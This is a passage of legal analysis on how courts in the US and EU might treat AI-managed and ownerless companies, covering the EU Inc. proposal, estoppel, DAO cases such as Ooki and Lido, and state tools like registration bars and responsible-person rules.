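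But an EU Inc. could not legally appoint an AI as a manager. Article 42 requires a board of "one or more natural persons", at least one of whom lives in the Union. This would also rule out the Dutch arrangement, because a company could not be a director. Directors could delegate their powers only to individuals. The European Commission does accept software in some other roles, since the same text would let member states approve "AI translation agents" whose work would count as a certified translation.

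A company could easily satisfy the rule without giving a human much influence. Companies may own shares in an EU Inc., and the shareholders' meeting may give the board binding instructions unless they conflict with the applicable rules. If Larkspur AIC owned all the shares, its AI agent could in practice write the instructions, and a retired accountant in Leipzig could carry them out as the only director. The proposal would protect the accountant from liability to the company for losses caused by following a lawful shareholder resolution.

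On paper, the accountant would have to do more than sign documents. Every director must act in good faith and with reasonable care, and must refuse any instruction to break the law. The public register would name the director and the sole shareholder, so an official who saw "Larkspur AIC" there would at least know where to begin an inquiry. The proposal also leaves states free to investigate fraud and abuse.

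Repasi, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, has suggested many changes in a draft report but would keep the requirement of human directors. One change would add a "steward-owned" EU Inc., in which nobody may both control the company and share in its profits. As in the ownerless company, no owner could run the business for personal gain, but somebody would still hold the shares that carry control and could dismiss the directors.

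The proposal is not yet law. Member state governments adopted their negotiating position on October 23 (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026). Their position drops a planned central register and a chapter on insolvency (EconoTimes, *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc*, 2026). The main dispute has been about workers. The Council would generally apply the employee participation rules of the state where a company has its registered office, which Esther Lynch, head of the European Trade Union Confederation, called "a loophole factory for multinationals". By the end of October, Euronews was asking whether the dispute was killing the plan (*EU Inc*, 2026).

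Parliament must adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council. Its calendar provisionally set a vote for November 12, but neither EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), on the first November session, nor European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), on the second, lists the proposal among the main votes. The Commission had hoped for a political agreement by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Matheson, but that now looks unlikely. Under the Commission's text, the new form would be available 12 months after the regulation entered into force. It would be optional, so founders who wanted a company as director could still use a Dutch BV.

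## What refusal would do, and where courts would probably draw the line

A court that refused to recognize a company would still have to deal with its warehouse, debts and staff. American courts have usually handled businesses without a valid charter by looking for people to take the company's place. Larkspur AIC has an owner who could do so, but the ownerless company might have no one.

### Who would own the assets and owe the debts

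If Larkspur AIC did not exist under the host state's law, the deed to the warehouse would name a buyer with no legal existence. The seller might ask for the building back, but a court would make the seller return the price. More probably, the court would treat the AIC as Larkspur Holdings trading under another name. Larkspur Holdings supplied the money, and anyone who does business without a separate company owns the assets and owes the debts personally. German courts have treated single-owner British companies managed from Germany this way.

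American cases about companies that lost their charters support the same conclusion. Under an old common-law rule, a dissolved corporation's land went back to whoever had granted it, and its debts disappeared. The Supreme Court declined to apply that rule in *Bacon v. Robertson* (1855). Mississippi had taken away a bank's charter, and the Court let the shareholders claim whatever remained after the bank's creditors were paid.

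A corporation without shareholders is harder to deal with. In 1887 Congress dissolved the Mormon church's corporation as part of its campaign against polygamy, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints v. United States* (1890). The Court compared a dissolved charitable corporation's personal property to the estate of someone who dies without heirs, which passes to the government. The government still had to use the church's property for charitable purposes. An ownerless warehouse company is not a charity, but the state might have the best claim to anything left after its creditors are paid. A court should therefore be wary of refusing recognition at the request of a government that would receive the company's property.

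Refusal could also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose the warehouse is worth $600,000, the injured truck driver has a judgment for $500,000, and Larkspur Holdings has no other assets and owes its own bank $1 million. Neither debt is secured. If the court recognizes the AIC, the driver collects in full, because a company's creditors are paid from its assets before its owner gets anything. If the court does not recognize it, the warehouse belongs to Larkspur Holdings, and the driver shares it with the bank. Together they are owed $1.5 million, so each gets 40% of what they are owed, and the driver receives $200,000. The driver would do better without the AIC only if Larkspur Holdings had substantial assets elsewhere.

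The warehouse staff could probably claim their wages from Larkspur Holdings as their real employer. But the accident insurance would name Larkspur AIC, and the insurer might argue that the company it had insured did not exist. Anyone who signed contracts for the AIC would also risk being bound by them. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, a person who signs for a company that they know or should know does not exist normally becomes a party to the contract. A local administrator who signed for the ownerless company could therefore become a party, although software could not.

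Refusal would also limit the state, which cannot fine a company or order it to replace its manager while insisting that the company does not exist.

### Why a company cannot deny its own existence

The ownerless company might argue that the host state's ban prevented it from existing, so the driver had sued nobody. A court would almost certainly reject this defense under the doctrine of estoppel, which stops people from denying facts that they led others to rely on. The company took deliveries, hired staff and opened a bank account as a company, so it would still be liable for its debts.

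Estoppel also binds people who deal with a company. In *Casey v. Galli* (1877), the Supreme Court did not let a shareholder avoid contributing to a failed bank's debts by disputing the bank's legal existence. In *Cranson v. IBM* (1964), a lawyer's oversight had delayed the filing of a new company's papers, and the company bought typewriters from IBM in the meantime. Maryland's highest court held that IBM could not collect the unpaid balance from Cranson, an officer of the company, because IBM had dealt with the business as a corporation. By the same reasoning, a customer who accepted refrigerators from Larkspur AIC could not then claim that the seller did not exist.

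The truck driver never chose to deal with the AIC, so estoppel under *Cranson* would not stop the driver from challenging the AIC's existence to reach Larkspur Holdings. Estoppel is also weaker against a statute that expressly denies a company legal existence, because people's conduct cannot normally override a legislature's decision. A court would then need another way to identify a defendant.

### Courts and organizations without a charter

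Two cases about blockchain-based decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) suggest how a court might do this. The first is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in 2023. An ordinary LLC ran a trading platform until August 2021, when it transferred control to a DAO. According to the commission, which regulates derivatives markets, the founders believed the change would put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

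The commission's statute applies to any "person", including associations. Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a person. The *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023) says that Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading and registration bans. The order also covered companies that hosted the DAO's website. But the DAO never appeared in court, so Orrick had to assume that the commission's factual claims were true. Four outside groups filed briefs, some disputing that the DAO was an association, but they could not contest the evidence as a defendant could.

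In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), from the same court, more of the people involved defended themselves. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards for confirming transactions on a blockchain, and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. Lido did not respond, but a company called Dolphin appeared instead. Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* describes Dolphin as "a shadowy entity". Dolphin argued that Lido was only autonomous software and could not be sued.

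Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument. According to the complaint, token holders voted on decisions, and Lido had a treasury and more than 70 employees. These were "the actions of an entity run by people". The judge also held that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they do not intend to.

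Samuels argued that Lido's partners were those able to take a meaningful part in running it. The judge let the claims continue against three investment firms that had allegedly influenced Lido's decisions or planned to. He dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed little more than that it had bought tokens. In a footnote, he contrasted Samuels's theory with the broader one a court had accepted in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), that every token holder was a partner. None of the three rulings followed a trial, and evidence could still show that Lido had different partners or was not a partnership.

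In both California cases, the organization's defenders denied that it was a legal entity, while the people seeking money from it argued that it was. A host state that refused to recognize an AI-managed company would be taking the same position as the defenders.

### Who the partners of an ownerless company would be

The *Lido* approach does not work well for an ownerless company. The company's founder has withdrawn, and one person cannot form a partnership anyway. Its employees earn wages and its lenders earn interest, but neither group owns the business. The AI system's developer may have a say in how the software works without owning a share of the company. California's definition of an unincorporated association also requires at least two persons joined for a common purpose.

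Dolphin's argument failed because people allegedly made Lido's decisions. The argument would be closer to the truth for a company whose governing agreement requires it to follow an AI system. If the founder still changed the system's instructions, or several investors secretly received the profits, a court might find that the company was an ordinary business with hidden partners. But if the founder had really given the company away, nobody would meet the *Lido* test.

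Refusing recognition would therefore leave the injured driver with claims only against the founder, the local administrator or the software developer, and the driver could recover only from one who was at fault. Recognition would let the driver sue the company itself, which owns a warehouse. A sensible court would recognize the company at least long enough to appoint a receiver, an official who would take control of the warehouse, sell it and pay the company's debts.

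The results are simpler for the other two kinds of company. If a court refused to recognize Larkspur AIC, its sole member would take its place. If it refused to recognize Brackley Storage, the company with the hired accountant, the two owners would probably be partners, but the accountant would not, since a monthly fee does not make anyone a co-owner.

### The unpaid invoice

The five disputes below take place in an American host state where, by law, AI is not a person and may not own property or manage a company. That law does not mention companies formed elsewhere.

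In the first, Larkspur AIC ships refrigerators from Delaware to a restaurant group in the host state, and the group refuses to pay. Delaware law determines whether Larkspur exists. The group dealt with Larkspur as a company, so estoppel applies, and under *Allenberg* the state cannot require Larkspur to register before its courts enforce an interstate sale. Larkspur would very likely collect. It would be less certain to win if it sold the refrigerators from its local warehouse, because the state could then require it to register before suing.

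Suing in federal court might not let an AIC avoid the host state's law. The judge in *Lido* explained that when a party is neither an individual nor a corporation, the law of the state where the federal court sits governs whether it can be sued. The same federal rule covers whether it can sue. An AIC resembles an LLC more than a corporation, so the host state's law might apply to it in both state and federal court.

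The group's best argument is that courts do not help people profit from illegal business. In *Hydrotech Systems v. Oasis Waterpark* (1991), California's supreme court did not let a New York company collect the rest of its fee for a surfing pool because the company had no contractor's license. But California's licensing statute expressly barred such lawsuits and existed to protect customers from bad contractors. The host state's ban has no such provision, and buying from an AI system rather than a human does not make a refrigerator work any worse.

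The group could also rely on the Delaware General Assembly draft, under which an AIC is deemed to have agreed that only the Court of Chancery may hear disputes about its transactions. A local judge might hold Larkspur to that agreement and dismiss the case. Larkspur could then sue in Delaware, if the courts there had jurisdiction over the group, and enforce the judgment in the host state.

### The injured driver

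The driver's claim against Larkspur AIC is the easiest of the five to predict. The law of the place of the accident governs it, and estoppel prevents the company from denying its own existence. A ban on AI personhood does not help the company either. The Ohio bill, for example, would void any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable, but the driver is suing the company that used the system.

The driver could also serve the lawsuit easily, because the draft requires every AIC to have a registered agent in Delaware with a staffed office. By contrast, Samuels needed the judge's permission to serve Lido by an alternative method. If the driver proves negligence, a judgment against the AIC is almost certain.

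The claim against Larkspur Holdings is much less certain. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that legal scholars have questioned who would be liable for an AI agent's bad behavior under Delaware's proposal. Most courts would start with Delaware's liability shield, which would probably protect Larkspur Holdings if the AIC had enough capital at the time and Larkspur Holdings had done nothing wrong itself.

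The driver's best reply is that an accident victim never accepted Delaware's rules, so the host state's law should decide whether the owner must pay. That argument has scholarly support, but few courts have adopted it. The driver might do better with the agent's records. The draft requires the agent to document every action and the owner to keep the company's records for at least two years after the trial. The Innovation Attorney asks whether an AIC's activity log could become the evidence that defeats its owner's liability shield. If the log showed that Larkspur Holdings had ignored repeated warnings about the loading dock, the driver could sue Larkspur for its own negligence.

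### Title to the warehouse

The host state's law governs the deed, but Delaware law determines whether the company existed to receive it. Once the seller has signed and delivered the deed, Larkspur AIC would very probably keep the warehouse even if a second buyer challenged its title. The Illinois court in *Spivey* rejected almost the same challenge.

*Fritts v. Palmer* (1889) is also useful to Larkspur. In that case, a Missouri company acquired land in Colorado without first meeting the state's conditions for foreign companies. The Supreme Court held that only Colorado could object to the violation, so private parties could not use it to claim the land. If this reasoning applies, the second buyer cannot enforce the host state's AI ban for private gain.

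The attorney general could try to enforce the statute. If it said only that AI may not own property, the company would have a good defense, because the company owns the land and the AI agent owns nothing. A clear ban on land ownership by all AI-managed companies would probably allow the state to force a sale, but the company would keep the proceeds. The state's best argument for going further is that the ban makes the deed void from the beginning. Courts tend to avoid that reading because it would also harm lenders and later buyers who had relied on the land records.

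Larkspur would be in a weaker position if the seller signed a contract and then refused to deliver the deed. A judge has discretion over whether to order the sale completed, and may refuse if completing it would lead to a violation of local law. If the ban did not mention foreign companies, Larkspur would probably still get the building, though this is only moderately certain. If it did not get the building, it could claim its deposit and perhaps damages.

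### The application to register

Registration is the closest call of the five disputes. States commonly may not reject a foreign LLC because its home law differs from theirs. If an AIC counts as a foreign LLC, that rule should also prevent a state from rejecting it for having an AI manager. The filing officer's job is also limited. A typical application asks for the company's name, home state, address and local agent, so the officer might learn about the AI manager only from the letters "AIC".

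The state has two respectable arguments. The first is that an AIC may not be an LLC. The second is that a recent ban on AI managers in "any" company is more specific than a general rule about differences between states' laws, so a court might apply the ban instead. Larkspur would be only slightly more likely than not to win, and it would probably lose in a state with an older version of the uniform LLC act.

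Losing would stop Larkspur from doing regular local business lawfully, but the company would keep its existing contracts and its warehouse.

### The owner's lawsuit over management

Suppose Larkspur Holdings replaces the AI agent with a newer one from another supplier. The first supplier says it is owed money and leaves the old agent in control of the door locks, the bank account and the staff schedule. Larkspur asks a court in the host state to order the first supplier to hand over control.

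Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law governs who manages the company. Under the Delaware draft, the manager is the AI agent that the member has designated, so the old agent has lost its position. The supplier's best argument is that the host state voids the appointment of any AI manager, so the court should not help replace one with another. A judge could accept this and still rule for Larkspur Holdings, because the draft requires the member to run an AIC that has no manager. Larkspur Holdings would very likely regain control of the warehouse, but the court might well decline to name the new agent as manager.

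The host state's courts could also leave the dispute to Delaware, since courts sometimes decline to hear cases about a foreign company's internal affairs when its home courts are better placed to hear them. But that would be a poor reason to leave a building in the supplier's hands for months, and a judge could order the locks opened while the parties argued in Delaware.

According to The Innovation Attorney, an AIC would probably still be bound by contracts that the old agent signed during the dispute if the other party had no way to know that the agent had exceeded its authority. Larkspur Holdings should therefore tell suppliers and the bank about the change before going to court.

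### Where the line would fall

The table gives the probable result for each kind of company, assuming that the companies' home states treat them as valid.

| Dispute and main rule | AI-managed: Larkspur AIC | Ownerless company | Nominee-run: Brackley Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoice: home state's law and estoppel | Very likely collects for an interstate sale | Probably collects for goods already delivered | Almost certainly collects |
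| Injury: law of the place of the accident | Company almost certainly liable if negligent. Owner probably protected | Company's assets very likely available. Nobody else liable without fault | Company almost certainly liable if negligent. Accountant liable for personal carelessness |
| Title: law of the place where the land is | Very probably keeps a completed purchase. Less certain to obtain an order completing one | Probably keeps a completed purchase. Unlikely to obtain an order completing one | Keeps the building unless the state has a ban on AI control and proves it applies |
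| Registration: host state's filing statute | Slightly more likely than not to succeed | Probably refused | Almost certainly registered |
| Management: internal affairs doctrine | Owner very likely regains control. Court may not name the new agent | No owner to sue. A creditor or the state might obtain a receiver | Owners can very likely dismiss the accountant |

A foreign AI-managed company has a strong case for recognition when it seeks payment for something it has delivered or defends property it has bought, because refusal would give somebody else an undeserved gain. Its case is weaker when it asks for permission to do more business. Courts would therefore probably protect past transactions but let the state restrict future operations, while accepting in both cases that the company exists. A statute that clearly denied the existence of such companies could lead courts to draw the line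 elsewhere, but it would face constitutional objections and the practical problems of dividing up the company's assets.

The ownerless company reaches the line sooner than Larkspur AIC does. If it sues for an unpaid invoice, the judge may ask who authorized the lawsuit, and the only accurate answer may be that an AI system did. That question doesn't arise for Larkspur AIC, because under the draft only its member may sue in its name.

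Brackley does better than Larkspur AIC in most of the disputes, mainly because nobody has to know about its AI agent. Discovery could remove that advantage by exposing the agent's role. For instance, if Brackley's owners had promised the accountant a bonus for approving everything the agent proposed, a court might treat the promise as an attempt to evade the ban and refuse to enforce it.

### Wyoming's bar on registration

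A state that objects to AI-managed companies has narrower tools than refusing recognition. For example, the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* forbids the state's filing office to register foreign DAOs. The bar is still in the 2026 code, under Wyoming Statutes' *Foreign decentralized autonomous organization*. The Wyoming Secretary of State's guide for applicants, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), includes the same rule for out-of-state DAOs.

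The provision is badly drafted. The act defines a DAO as an LLC organized under Wyoming's own DAO chapter, so under a literal reading no foreign DAO could exist. A court would probably give the provision some meaning by applying it to similar organizations formed elsewhere. Extending it to an AIC would be difficult, because an AIC need not use a blockchain or let its members vote through software.

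The bar would also be vulnerable under the Commerce Clause. Wyoming lets its own DAOs be "algorithmically managed" but refuses to register foreign ones, so it treats DAOs differently based on where they were formed. The state could argue that it needs control over their software, since it requires algorithmically managed DAOs to use updatable smart contracts and identify them publicly, but it could impose the same requirements on foreign DAOs. Wyoming's general LLC law also prevents an unregistered foreign company from suing in the state's courts, so a company that can never register would be permanently shut out. That would violate *Allenberg* if the company wanted to enforce an interstate contract.

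Few DAOs have much reason to challenge the bar, because founders can live anywhere and form a Wyoming DAO for $100, as long as they have a registered agent in the state. The rule mainly steers business to Wyoming's own register, and the dormant Commerce Clause forbids rules with that purpose.

A state could more easily defend refusing to register foreign AI-managed companies if it also banned local ones. It would still need a clear statute, and it could not use the refusal to block interstate sales. In the European Union, *Centros* indicates that a member state generally could not refuse to register a branch of another member state's company on the ground that AI manages it.

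### Restricting assets and requiring a responsible person

A ban on particular assets or trades is more likely to survive a court challenge. A state could bar all AI-managed companies from owning farmland or storing explosives but still let them sell ordinary household goods. The farmland cases suggest that the state should treat local and foreign companies alike, give companies time to sell property they already own, and avoid exceptions that favor residents. An EU member state would also have to show that the restriction was suitable and necessary.

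Requiring a responsible human is the best of these tools when the state's main concern is accountability. The law could require every company that lets software run a warehouse to name a person who can stop the software and who must act on serious safety warnings. This would fit the internal affairs doctrine better than a rule about who may hold the title of manager, because it would regulate activity within the state. It should also pass the constitutional tests if it applies to everyone and the person can live in any state. In the EU, it would have to be a general safety rule, not a special duty for foreign branches.

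Larkspur AIC could comply fairly easily. Delaware's draft would make Larkspur Holdings swear, before it joined the trial, that it was technically able to terminate the AI agent. Holdings would also have to give the AIC's registered agent the name and contact details of the individual who acts for Holdings. The host state could ask for that person's name too and require them to be reachable whenever the warehouse is open. The ownerless company could comply only by giving someone power over its AI system, which would end the arrangement its founder wanted.

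### Removing the owner's liability shield

Taking away the liability shield could cost Larkspur Holdings as much as refusing recognition, and it would be harder to defend than a safety rule. Most states apply the law of the company's home state to an owner's liability, and a state that removed protection only from foreign owners would invite a discrimination claim. The state could avoid much of this problem by making anyone who deploys an AI agent directly liable for specified kinds of harm. Larkspur Holdings would then owe the driver compensation for its own conduct, and the court could leave the AIC's shield in place for other debts.

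Making the owner pay may still not be enough. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many companies with little capital. Delaware's trial would make this harder because each new use of an AI agent needs its own application, but a permanent law might not have that check.

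Zucca would combine liability across companies under common control. If Larkspur Holdings put each warehouse into a separate AIC, the driver could collect from all of them. Zucca also notes that many companies may use the same AI model, so one defect could cause accidents at all of them at once, and their owners might not have enough money to pay everyone. Zucca would therefore make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability.

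A host state could adopt developer liability as part of its own accident law, and courts would probably uphold it for injuries within the state. They would be less likely to uphold a rule combining the liability of several foreign companies, because it disregards the legal boundaries that the home state created between them. A court would be more likely to accept such a rule for accident victims than for lenders who knew which company they were dealing with.

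### Agreements between regulators

Section 8012(c) of the Delaware draft could help settle some of these questions before anyone sues. It lets the sandbox committee make agreements with state, federal or foreign regulators that could allow Delaware's participants to operate elsewhere and companies authorized elsewhere to join the trial in Delaware. For example, a neighboring state might let Larkspur AIC run one warehouse there if a named person could shut down the agent and local inspectors could see its safety records.

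Such an agreement is the least likely of these tools to end in a lawsuit, because the host state has accepted it. But a regulator can agree only to what its own legislature allows. If the host state's statute bans AI managers, its filing office cannot waive the ban at Delaware's request. The agreement also could not take away the injured driver's right to sue unless the host state's law allowed it. Ordinary cooperation of this kind would probably not need Congress's approval, which the Constitution requires for agreements that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense.

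Delaware's draft would need some changes before the agreements could work as planned. It proposes to admit companies authorized elsewhere, but another section limits applications to entities organized under Delaware law. Its confidentiality rules would also have to let officials share records with regulators in other American states, because a host state would have little reason to admit the AIC if it could not find out how the agent had behaved.
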